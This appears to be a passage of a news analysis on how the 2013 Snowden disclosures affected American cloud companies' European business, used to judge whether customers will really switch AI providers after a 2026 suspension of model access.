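In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much data the agency obtained from American internet companies. Two months later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that US cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the cost to the wider industry could reach $180 billion.

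The think tank relied partly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud company, and 56% said they were less likely to use one.

Some customers left American providers. In 2014 the German government announced that it would end a network contract with Verizon. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the market researcher Synergy. Europeans clearly did not abandon American clouds, though Amazon might have grown faster without the revelations.

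The disclosures had a more lasting effect on the law. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, an agreement that companies used to transfer personal data to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. American cloud companies kept much of their European business partly by adding data centres in Europe and strengthening encryption. Anthropic's plan to let customers hold their own stored prompts is a similar concession.

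The 2013 record is a good reason to discount what buyers say they will do. In Bitkom's spring survey, 20% of cloud users firmly intended to change provider at some point, but if the past is a guide, many of them will not. But surveillance did not interrupt anyone's service in 2013, so a company could disapprove of it and carry on working. In June 2026 the models became unavailable, and a longer suspension would make switching far more attractive.
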